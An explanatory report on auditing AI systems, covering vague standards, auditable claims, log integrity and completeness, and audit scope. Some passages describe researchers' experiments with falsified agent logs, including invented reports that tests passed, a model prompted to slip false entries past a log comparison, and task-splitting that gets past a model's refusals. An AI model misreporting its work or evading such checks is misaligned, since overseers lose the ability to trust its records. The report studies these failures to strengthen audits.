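The result depends heavily on choices by the analyst, such as an estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample. STRmix, one of the two leading programs, had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide by March 2025. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in real cases, and a 2020 standard called ASB 018 sets requirements for these tests. One aim of the tests is to find where the software fails so that the laboratory can restrict its use.

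*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares the aims of the standard with five public reports of such tests. It concludes that all five could count as compliant, although none set restrictions based on the failures observed. The laboratories mainly tested the software in isolation, although the standard envisages testing the wider process, including the people who use the software. The reports also left out details that an outsider would need to verify them. Jin and colleagues trace these gaps partly to the standard's vague wording, because a laboratory told to "address" or "consider" a matter can comply with little or no testing.

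Courts rely on these tests. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including ASB's, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded results from samples that fell outside the limits established by the laboratories' tests. An audit that sets limits can therefore help a court exclude unreliable evidence, whereas a finding of compliance alone favours admission. Jin and colleagues studied only five reports and did not show that the software had given a wrong answer in any particular case.

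Defenders of audits largely accept these criticisms of current practice and propose reforms. Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require audits by professionals who follow established standards under official oversight, as in financial auditing. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, agree that current approaches can be actively harmful. They think internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and industry-written standards lack credibility. Brundage and colleagues propose that every auditor state how much assurance the audit provides, and that a new body supervise auditors. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify minimum activities and who must perform them, and that people outside the laboratories help write those standards.

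These remedies may conflict. A precise list of required tests makes it harder for a laboratory to do almost nothing, but it also gives the laboratory a list to work through, which is what Power feared. Brundage and colleagues try to avoid this by standardising the process while letting auditors choose their methods and widen their scope when they find something unexpected. The audit then depends more on the auditor's judgement, so readers need some way to check the auditor. Jin and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of the five DNA audits only because the reports were public.

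## Turning a statement about an AI system into a claim that can be checked

The forensic laboratories could comply with their standard after little testing because it only required them to "address" or "consider" certain matters. A company's statement about its own AI system can be even vaguer. An auditor can't check "Our system is safe" against the evidence because the statement doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or for which use.

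ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, discourages the word "safe". It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Every product carries some risk, but the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. The guide recommends naming the objective instead, for example a "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than a "safe" one. This gives an auditor a specific property to test.

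Even careful claims can leave important terms undefined. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found no definition of "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "AI model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around the language model, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The same evidence could be enough to support the claim under one reading but not under another.

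Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a checkable claim about robustness must name the system or component, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. For example, a developer might claim that an image classifier stays at least 90 percent accurate when testers add random noise of a stated severity. An auditor can check that claim, but the result would not show how accurate the classifier is in fog.

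When nobody can say how safe a system is in absolute terms, a developer can compare it with another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of claiming that a system is at least as safe as its previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks. Such a claim is easier to check than an absolute one, but if the previous version was dangerous, the new one could meet it and still be dangerous.

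### What auditors require before they start

Accountants met the same difficulty when clients asked them to check things other than financial accounts, such as a company's contribution to sustainable development. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the rules for this work in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers evidence and reports a conclusion that should give readers more confidence in how someone has measured a subject against criteria. Before accepting the work, the practitioner must establish that the preconditions hold. The two that matter most for AI are that the criteria are suitable and that the practitioner expects to be able to obtain the evidence.

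Suitable criteria have five characteristics:

- Relevance: they produce information that helps readers make decisions.
- Completeness: they omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they produce unbiased information.
- Understandability: readers can understand the results.

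Vague expectations do not qualify. If the lender in the earlier example had promised only "accurate" forecasts, one auditor might have accepted an error of three percentage points and another rejected it. The lender actually promised to forecast defaults to within one point in every band of scores, which is reliable in the standard's sense. That promise may still be incomplete for a reader who also wants to know whether the model treats women fairly.

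The standard presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. A vague phrase in a statute is therefore initially presumed suitable, while the same phrase in a company's brochure would not be.

A practitioner may be unable to obtain evidence because the company has deleted its documents, has poor information systems or restricts access. If the preconditions are not met and nobody can fix the problem, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires it. A report produced under such a legal requirement may not claim to follow the standard. A practitioner who discovers after accepting the engagement that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. One who continues must give a qualified conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to give any.

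### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapt these preconditions to AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions such as sending emails. They call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. The policy that the agent must follow, and which version of it.
2. The actions and the period that the claim covers.
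3. The records needed to check the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who or what writes each one.
4. The decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

In accountants' terms, the policy is the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. The writers of the records matter because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The statement "Our agent is safe" does not specify a policy, the actions and period covered, the records, or who wrote them.

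A company needs to set the period and settle how it interprets the policy before it sees the records. Otherwise it could end the period the day before a violation, or reinterpret the policy so that the violation complied with it. The IAASB similarly bars practitioners from agreeing to change the terms of an engagement without reasonable justification, and from disregarding evidence obtained before the change.

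### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

*Auditable Agents* judges one action at a time, and a missing required field can leave that judgement undecidable. Zhao and colleagues extend this to claims that every action in a given scope met a policy, and define three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action within the scope violated the policy.
- Supported: the evidence shows that the records captured every action within the scope, and each of those actions complied.
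- Undecidable: neither of these holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

The first two verdicts demand very different amounts of evidence. If the claim covers *n* actions and P(*k*) means that action *k* complied, the claim is

P(1) and P(2) and … and P(*n*)

One false term makes the whole claim false. To support the claim, an auditor has to establish every term and the value of *n*. Suppose an agent's log lists 400 emails, and the auditor confirms that 399 complied but cannot find the approval record for the last. The claim is undecidable. If the auditor finds that record, the claim still lacks support until the auditor rules out a 401st email.

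Contradicting a claim can also require a complete record, if the violation is a failure to do something, such as giving an approval. If the log of approvals has gaps in the relevant period, someone may have given the approval even though the log doesn't show it.

Whether a claim is easier to support or to refute depends on its form. "The company tested the model before launch" is true if the company ran even one test, so a single authentic, dated report can support it. Refuting it requires ruling out every test the company could have run before launch.

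The rule is also stricter than ordinary assurance. Under the IAASB's standard, a misstatement is material only if it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. A practitioner who finds that a company met nine legal provisions and broke a tenth must therefore judge whether it complied as a whole. Zhao and colleagues leave aside both materiality and sampling. A company that wants to allow for rare failures can instead claim that at least 99 percent of emails complied, but an auditor who checks only a sample then needs a statistical rule for deciding whether to accept that claim.

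### An email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues apply their definition to an invented firm whose agent reads a folder of legal documents, summarises it and emails documents. They wrote the example for teaching and ran no agent, so it illustrates the method but does not test it. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". They rewrite this as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

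| Element | Entry for the March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends the email, and the grant must name the recipient and identify the attachment |
| Actions and period | Everything the agent emailed outside the firm with a file attached, from the first to the last day of March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log; a log of grants, written by the authorization server; a log of deliveries, written by the mail gateway |
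| Decision rule | The three verdicts above, with the gateway's log, if complete, showing which emails went out |

A grant here is a permission that the authorization server issues and logs. The server and the gateway are separate from the agent, so the agent does not write their records. For each attachment, the gateway also calculates a hash, a value that changes if the file changes.

The auditor's finding depends on which records turn up:

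- **Configuration only.** The agent's settings include an approval step and let it email any address. They show what the agent could do, but record no emails, so the claim about March is undecidable.
- **Three matching records.** The server logged a person's approval of one email at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged its delivery four seconds later, to the same recipient and with the same attachment hash. The agent's log agrees. This email complied, but the auditor still has to check the others.
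- **A confirmation without a grant.** On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. Someone using an employee's account had clicked to confirm it in the agent's chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant for it. This one email contradicts the March claim.
- **A missing log.** For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Whether this email complied is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.
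- **An extra email.** The agent's log has valid signatures and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The server has no grant for the fourth. It may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so the finding for this email is undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

As the last case shows, valid signatures are not enough because they authenticate the entries in a log but cannot reveal an email that the agent never logged.

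The email to the press address shows how much the rewriting matters. Someone apparently confirmed it, so the firm could argue that its original statement was true of that email. P-7 is stricter, because the approval must be a grant tied to the recipient and the attachment. It is looser in other ways, since it doesn't cover emails without attachments and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. Zhao and colleagues defend such batches, arguing that asking a person to approve every action separately may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The auditor's verdict contradicts the March claim, but whether it also refutes the firm's original statement depends on what "approves" meant.

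### Criteria that need judgement

The records could show whether a grant existed, but not what the person who approved it understood. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that compliance with a rule such as "discloses no identifying information" can't be determined from the fields of a log, because someone has to interpret the text.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, starting in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. An auditor can test whether an overseer can stop the system by asking them to do it, but it is much harder to observe whether they stay alert to automation bias.

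A company can easily prove that an employee pressed an approval button for every decision, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires more than a person being involved in the decisions. A supervisor who monitors the system and can intervene may protect people better than an employee who approves each decision without thinking.

Dividing the duty into smaller questions makes it easier to check, but some of those questions still require judgement. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) breaks Article 14 into guiding questions for recruitment systems. One is who is responsible for human oversight, which a company's documents can show. Another is whether the overseers are "adequately trained" to recognise risks. Attendance records would show that they took a course, but someone would still have to decide whether it was adequate.

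Numbers can help auditors judge human oversight, but they cannot replace that judgement. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often overseers reject or correct a model's output, why they do so and how long they take. It adds that a high correction rate is not necessarily a good sign, so auditors should also review individual cases. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Two overseers review them separately, and each reverses 50, a correction rate of 5 percent. The first reverses only the wrong ones, so all 1,000 final decisions are right. The second reverses only correct ones, so 100 final decisions are wrong.

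Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested which defects a mechanical check can catch in written reasons for decisions. He took three invented decision records and made 164 variants, each with one defect. Software that compared the variants with the required format rejected every one that lacked a required field and accepted all the rest. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were empty. Brandes concludes that a reader has to judge whether the reasons are specific enough to use, and that no check on the record alone can show whether they are true. The test covered one format and defects he chose himself, so it does not show how often real records have these defects.

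A criterion can require judgement and still be suitable. The IAASB expects practitioners to use professional judgement throughout their work, but it considers a criterion reliable only if different practitioners get reasonably consistent results with it. An auditor could check the consistency of "adequately trained" by having two experts separately assess the same 50 overseers. If they disagree about half of them, the criterion needs more detail before anyone relies on a verdict.

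### Breaking a legal duty into criteria

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes the criterion audit as a way to supply that detail. An independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard by checking it against a public list of conditions. The system must satisfy every condition, and each condition must let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence available during the audit.

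They developed their list for a New York City law that requires a "bias audit" of automated hiring tools. The law explicitly requires an analysis of whether a tool favours some groups by race, ethnicity or sex, based on the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the tool recommends 400 of the men and 300 of the women for interviews. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the employer then hires 50 men and 45 women, the ratio based on hires is 0.045 / 0.050 = 0.90. The criteria require a company to justify any ratio below 0.8, so it would have to justify its result only if it used interviews as the outcome. Another criterion therefore requires the company to justify its choice of outcome, and the auditor judges whether that choice is appropriate.

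The full list has 14 criteria, most of them divided into more detailed conditions. Eight concern the analysis of impact ratios, three concern who in the company is accountable for bias, and three concern its assessment of risks. Some of the detailed conditions leave much less to the auditor than others:

| Condition | How the auditor settles it |
|---|---|
| The company completed a risk assessment less than a year before the audit report | Compare two dates |
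| The company used the prescribed statistical test for its sample size | Check the calculation |
| Whoever is accountable for bias has influence over changes to the product | Read that person's or committee's terms of reference, interview staff, and judge whether the influence is real |
| The company assessed the risks "in a sufficiently rigorous manner" | Judge the assessment as a whole |

The company usually does the analysis itself and submits documents. The auditor forms a preliminary opinion, verifies the evidence (for example, by watching staff repeat a calculation), and publishes a report showing which criteria the company met.

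The method makes the remaining judgements easier to find and challenge. An outsider who disagrees with a verdict can see whether the dispute concerns the choice of outcome or the rigour of the risk assessment. But writing the criteria involves interpreting the law. The six criteria on accountability and risk go beyond the law's explicit minimum. Lam and colleagues added them because they doubt that a company can analyse bias reliably without knowing where it might arise or who is responsible for it. A company could therefore publish every ratio that the law requires and still fail their audit. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, which performs these audits, and acknowledge a business interest in the wide adoption of audits.

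Audit criteria based on a law depend on how that law is written. If the law is too broad, the audit may be too weak to force meaningful change, and if it is too restrictive, the audit may become a box-ticking exercise. The New York law specifies in detail how companies must disclose impact ratios but does not require them to reduce the bias that the ratios reveal, so the audit criteria do not require it either.

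### What a narrower claim leaves out

Narrowing a claim reduces how much of the system's behavior it covers. Suppose the firm's agent sent 5,000 external emails between January and June, of which 400 went out in March with attachments. If all 400 met P-7, the March claim is true, but it covers only 8 percent of the emails. The agent could have disclosed a client's secrets in the text of any of the others. A reader who remembers only that auditors confirmed the firm's claim about email approval will trust the agent more than the evidence warrants.

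A company can also choose to have only the part that makes it look best audited. The IAASB's standard allows an audit of one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, but the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. When a company asks for an audit of a few successful programmes, the auditor may have to consider whether it is leaving out more important ones that did worse. Under the standard, an audit is also more likely to serve a rational purpose if the people who will use the report helped choose the criteria. In the email case, those people might be the firm's clients, who might care more about confidential text than about attachments.

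Zhao and colleagues' worksheet puts the original statement next to the rewritten claim and lists what still cannot be checked, so readers can see what was lost in the rewriting. They advise companies to write each public claim in auditable form before publishing it and to keep the completed worksheet with the claim.

A company could also try to establish the broad claim by combining many narrow ones that cover every month, every kind of email and every policy that matters. It would then need to argue that these claims together amount to "safe", with no important hazard missing. Logs cannot settle that, because they show whether the agent followed the policies the company wrote, and the company may not have written one for the missing hazard.

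## Records: logs, documentation and whether they are complete

An auditor usually arrives after the events in question, and so depends on what people and machines recorded at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* illustrates this with an invented bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, and underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income. To judge whether the chatbot was operating as approved, the bank must find out which version of the model the customer used, which prompt and settings were active, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change since. In many companies, the answers are scattered across configuration files, testing software and email threads, if they were recorded.

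### Which record answers which question

The paper specifies what to record at each stage of a language model's lifecycle, from collecting training data to handling incidents. Most of the scheme would suit other AI systems too.

| Record | Typical contents | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Source, licence, filtering and version of each dataset | What did the model learn from, and was the developer allowed to use it? |
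| Model and configuration versions | Identifiers and dates for the model, prompts, tools and safety filters | What exactly was running at the time? |
| Test reports | Results, test data, known limitations | What did the developer know before release? |
| Approvals | Who decided, why, for which uses and on what conditions | Who authorised the system, and did it stay within those conditions? |
| Decision and action logs | Inputs, outputs, actions and times | What did the system do in this case? |
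| Incident reports | When someone noticed the problem, who examined it, what they decided | How did the company respond? |

The paper recommends that companies record waivers and attestations as well as approvals. A waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, a named person vouches for something, such as a dataset's licence.

Auditors often need to combine several records. Good test results for version 3 of a bank's chatbot are weak evidence about version 4, so an auditor has to know which version a customer used. The paper therefore proposes a single chronological trail in which every entry uses the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments. If the chatbot went live on 9 May and the approval is dated 12 May, the auditor can see at once that the bank released it before it was approved.

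An audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If complaints doubled in the week after a bank changed its AI system's prompt, the new prompt may have caused the increase, or interest rates may have risen that same week.

Companies often lack these records for ordinary reasons. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documentation as slow and optional, partly because they work on several fast-moving projects at once. Healthcare staff, by contrast, must follow enforced rules about what to document.

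### What an entry has to contain

A log can include every action and still omit details an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of an AI agent that queries a database. If the log shows that a query took place but omits the query itself and the data it returned, the auditor can count the agent's queries but cannot tell whether it looked up anyone it shouldn't have. The paper separately measures coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the share of required details preserved for each action.

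A missing detail in a log can make it impossible to tell whether a system complied with a rule. The paper proves that a longer log does not help if no relevant entry contains that detail. Zhao and colleagues found such a gap in a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's seven minimum fields for logs of agents' actions include the action requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. If a company logged only these fields, an auditor could not tell whether all its agents' emails went to clients.

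The log also has to show what happened around an action. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email and its approval, the auditor cannot tell this from a case in which nothing went wrong. A log with no blocked attempts may also mean either that there were none or that the software doesn't record them. *Auditable Agents* suggests explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but considers the problem unsolved.

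Details lost from records are hard to recover. The paper describes a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that someone with the key can later identify which agent wrote which passage. In tests with all identifying labels removed, it attributed 21 to 25 percent of the material to the right agent, compared with at most about 4 percent for the alternatives. The method's developers ran these tests themselves. The method cannot show whether an action complied with a policy.

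### How a hash chain exposes later edits

Even a detailed log is weak evidence if its owner can change it without being detected. A common protection is the hash chain, in which the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash.

A reader can check a toy hash chain by hand. A lender logs the credit scores of three borrowers, and its rules forbid loans to anyone who scores below 50. The chain starts from an agreed value of 10. For each entry, the software multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the score and keeps the last two digits.

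| Entry | Score | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 7 × 10 + 64 = 134 | 34 |
| 2 | 38 | 7 × 34 + 38 = 276 | 76 |
| 3 | 71 | 7 × 76 + 71 = 603 | 03 |

The second loan broke the rules. A manager who wants to hide this changes the score from 38 to 58. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 34 + 58 = 296, so the hash should be 96, but the log contains 76. The manager could also replace 76 with 96, but then the third entry's hash would be wrong, because 7 × 96 + 71 = 743 gives 43 instead of 03. Deleting the second entry doesn't work either, because the third would then follow directly from the first and its hash should be 09.

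Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which covers the whole entry and has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. In the toy version, the manager could look for another score that gives 76, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

The manager can still escape detection by recalculating every hash from the altered entry onwards. The log then contains the hashes 34, 96 and 43, which are all correct for the false scores. Digital signatures make this harder. The software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot sign the altered entries. But the lender holds the key, so a manager with access to it can sign the false log.

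The lender can make such a change detectable by giving the latest hash to someone else. If it sent the final value, 03, to an outside party on the evening of the third loan, the auditor can compare it with the 43 in the rewritten log. The outside party can be a public timestamping service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) builds on designs that regularly write a log's hash to a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Such a checkpoint protects only what was logged before it, and it does not help if the manager changed the score that day before the hash was sent.

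Outside checkpoints also matter for deletions, because replaying a hash chain cannot by itself rule out a shortened log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* says that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log. But if the lender removes the third entry, the first two still have the correct hashes, 34 and 76, and only the outside copy of 03 shows that the log used to be longer.

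### Events that nobody logged

Suppose the lender made a fourth loan on the same day, to someone with a score of 30, and its software never logged it. The three entries, their hashes, their signatures and the outside checkpoint would all be correct. The software calculates the chain from the entries it receives, so an unlogged event leaves no trace in the chain. Serial numbers would reveal a gap only if someone other than the lender's software issued them.

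Integrity and completeness are separate properties of a record. A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since they were written, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. *Auditable Agents* grades the protection of logs, from weakest to strongest, as none, append-only, hash-chained or signed, but even the highest grade concerns only integrity. Financial auditors have long tested completeness separately. They start from an outside source, such as a supplier's confirmation of what a company owes, and check that the debt appears in the company's books.

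Zhao and colleagues state the problem as a short proof, which they call the "same records" lemma. Suppose a lender claims that an employee checked every loan, and its log lists three loans, all checked. If those were the only loans, the claim is true. If there was a fourth that nobody checked or logged, the claim is false, but the log is the same. Any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" in the first, so a reliable rule has to return "undecidable".

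Three conditions follow for anyone who wants to support a claim that every action of an AI agent complied with a policy:

- **Independent coverage.** The evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation. One way is a record that the agent and its operators do not write, such as the log of a mail gateway that every email has to pass. The auditor compares the two logs in both directions.
- **Approval bound to the action.** If the policy requires a person's approval, independent records must show that someone approved this particular action, including the details that determine its effect. In the earlier email example, these were the recipient and the attachment.
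- **Completeness beyond integrity.** Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the agent's own log cannot establish the claim, because an omitted violation leaves all of them unchanged.

The proof assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents any, and that independent records are accurate. Dropping these assumptions would add possible histories, making a claim even harder to support. Meeting the conditions may not be enough either, because the gateway's log is also incomplete if the agent can send messages that bypass the gateway.

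### A self-kept log against an outside one

The lemma shows what a self-kept log cannot do, but not whether a second log works in practice. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on agents that write software. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and usually also writes the only record of what happened. None of the 16 harnesses and other agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

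In the central experiment, the harness aider kept a hash chain over its own log and was modified to write false records during 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs, and in the other 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that all the software's tests had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

A separate program outside the harness kept a second log. It recorded all messages between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. An automatic comparison then flagged items that appeared in only one of the two logs. It caught all 14 omissions and all 14 invented entries, and raised no false alarms on 28 accurate records from the same harness.

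The hash chain's score of zero was predictable, since the chain covered whatever the harness wrote, true or false. The outside log's perfect score was the easiest to achieve, because the researchers planted the faults themselves and used one simple harness. They then ran harder tests, altering copies of genuine records and giving the comparison one record at a time, as an auditor would receive it.

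| Test | Faults found | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False records written during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered records in five formats, from runs with a different model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exceptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with all exceptions |
| Altered records from a third company's model, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

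The exceptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model. In the middle test, the researchers added some exceptions after seeing the records, so the single false alarm understates how often the method raises them. The last row is better evidence because the researchers could not adjust the rules to fit the records.

The comparison also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. When a model sends the harness SWE-agent several commands in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single command, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its logs lacked some of the model's commands in 19 of 28 runs with the third company's model, with no sign in the logs that anything was missing.

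Reading a record carefully was a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Dai and colleagues showed language models 115 altered records as well as the unaltered originals. The model that best told them apart flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals. A panel of human readers flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals.

The outside log also has weaknesses. The researchers asked a model that knew the rules to slip in false entries. It succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from the record, because the comparison checked only whether the sentence had ever occurred. After a one-line fix, the model failed in all 50 further attempts. The researchers also built a harness that reported a failed software test as a pass, both in its own log and to the model, so the false result also entered the outside record of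 messages. The outside record of processes still exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which the test failed, because it contained the failure code returned by the test program.

All of this depends on an honest operator, since whoever runs the outside log could rewrite it. For the last set of runs, the researchers obtained the model company's own copies of all 708 exchanges, which matched the outside log exactly. An auditor who cannot get such copies has to trust the operator. The experiments covered 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for days or act by telephone.

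### Article 12 and the logging standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to technically allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and help its maker and users monitor it after it goes on sale. Systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must meet additional requirements. Articles 11 and 18 cover the accompanying documents.

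The article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, as Zhao and colleagues point out. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, the article also does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. A company could therefore meet the duty with a log that it writes itself and can edit without leaving a trace.

Two standards are meant to supply some of the detail. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), describes common capabilities and requirements for logging and a model for organising the information, for use with a risk management system. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, and Zhao and colleagues found it still at that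 stage in September.

The European draft standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international standard and is tied more closely to the Act. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent it out for comment on 28 May 2026. Its status at the end of September was "Under Approval", and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027.

CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* ties the amount of logging to the possible harm. The company has to choose a suitable level of traceability, and if a harm would be irreversible, it must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. A log deleted after six months would be of no use for an illness that appears after two years. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a missing approval could count as one.

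The draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, a broader meaning than the one used here. But it defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning from the system's own logs. By the "same records" lemma, these logs cannot rule out an event that the system failed to record. Zhao and colleagues recommend that standards require a named second writer to record each kind of consequential action, and require the two records to be compared regularly.

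### Privacy, storage and writing for the auditor

Keeping good records has drawbacks, and the loss of privacy is the hardest to reduce. A mortgage chatbot's log may contain details of customers' debts, illnesses and divorces, and European data protection law prohibits companies from keeping more personal data than they need. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges the conflict and suggests redaction, encryption and selective recording, but does not establish which of these would leave enough detail for an audit.

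*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes storing hashes and redacted summaries in the main audit trail and keeping the full text in a separate log with stricter access. If a bank using this design later produces a chatbot conversation, an auditor can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. But if the bank has deleted the conversation, the hash cannot show whether the chatbot gave bad advice. Hashes also don't always protect privacy, since anyone can recover a phone number from its hash by hashing every possible number until one matches. The paper also warns that logs can become a means of watching employees, and recommends that companies log who reads them.

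Storage and speed are smaller obstacles. In the last set of Dai and colleagues' runs, the outside log needed to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but it was actually 2.78 times their size because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. At those ratios, a company with 10 terabytes of agent records would need about 11 to 28 terabytes more. *Auditable Agents* describes a tool that checks each action against a policy before the agent carries it out, and then writes a signed, hash-chained entry. The tool added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The researchers who reported this delay also developed the tool, and no outside group has repeated the measurement.

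People may also write records with the auditor in mind, as Power's critique would predict. A manager who has to give a reason for every approval may paste the same sentence each time. Logs that software writes automatically are less likely to be shaped this way, because nobody composes them for a reader, although someone still chooses which events to log.

Timestamps from outside the company help auditors detect backdated documents, such as those staff write just before the audit and date to the previous year. If the company had to file a hash of each risk assessment with an outside party before release, an auditor could tell whether the document existed then.

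## Inspection: what is examined and how much access the auditor has

Records cover only what someone decided to log, so auditors also query models, read code, visit data centres and question staff. What they can conclude depends on which of these they examine and how much access the company gives them.

### Model, system or organisation

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. The model is the set of weights that turns a question into an answer. The system includes the model and the software around it, such as the system prompt, a database of drug leaflets, and filters that block some questions and answers. The organisation trains the model, decides when to release it and secures the computers that store it.

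The claim that the chatbot never recommends more than the maximum dose on the leaflet is about the whole system. Testing the model alone could mislead an auditor in either direction, because a filter might catch the model's mistakes, or a sound model might be given an outdated leaflet. Other claims are about the organisation, such as that nobody outside the company can copy the model, and testing the chatbot's answers can't provide evidence for or against them.

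Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by judging the whole from only one part. In one of their examples, a company protects its public interface well, by checking users' identities, limiting their requests and watching for abuse, but keeps the model's weights in poorly guarded storage. An auditor who examined only the interface could truthfully report that it was secure, yet a thief who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere without the company's filters. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

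Abstraction errors can arise in other ways:

- The auditor examines the company's best-known product and misses a riskier one, such as an internal tool with wider permissions.
- The company keeps the same model but loosens a filter or adds a tool after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat, but help with it when other software feeds it the task in small steps.

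The opposite mistake is also possible, since strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities from doing much harm.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. The hardware can reveal activity that no document mentions. Suppose a company has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records show 4.5 million for training, 1.7 million for serving customers, and 0.4 million for repairs and idle time. The remaining 0.6 million chip-hours, about 8 percent, may reflect careless records or a model that the company did not disclose. The auditor cannot tell which from the total, and the method misses any chips that the auditor does not know about. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such accounting is technically difficult.

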